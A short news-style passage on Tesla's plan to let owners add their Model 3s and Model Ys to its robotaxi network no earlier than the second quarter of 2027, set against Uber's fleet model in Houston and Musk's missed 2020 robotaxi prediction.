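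Tesla may also get cars from its customers. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving software, told investors in October that owners could add their Model 3s and Model Ys to the robotaxi network in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, IT之家 reported. Tesla would then have more cars in Houston without paying for them, much as Uber does with its human drivers, possibly around the time Uber's robotaxis arrive. But Tesla must first release software that can drive those cars unsupervised, and it missed Musk's earlier prediction of a million robotaxis on the road by 2020.
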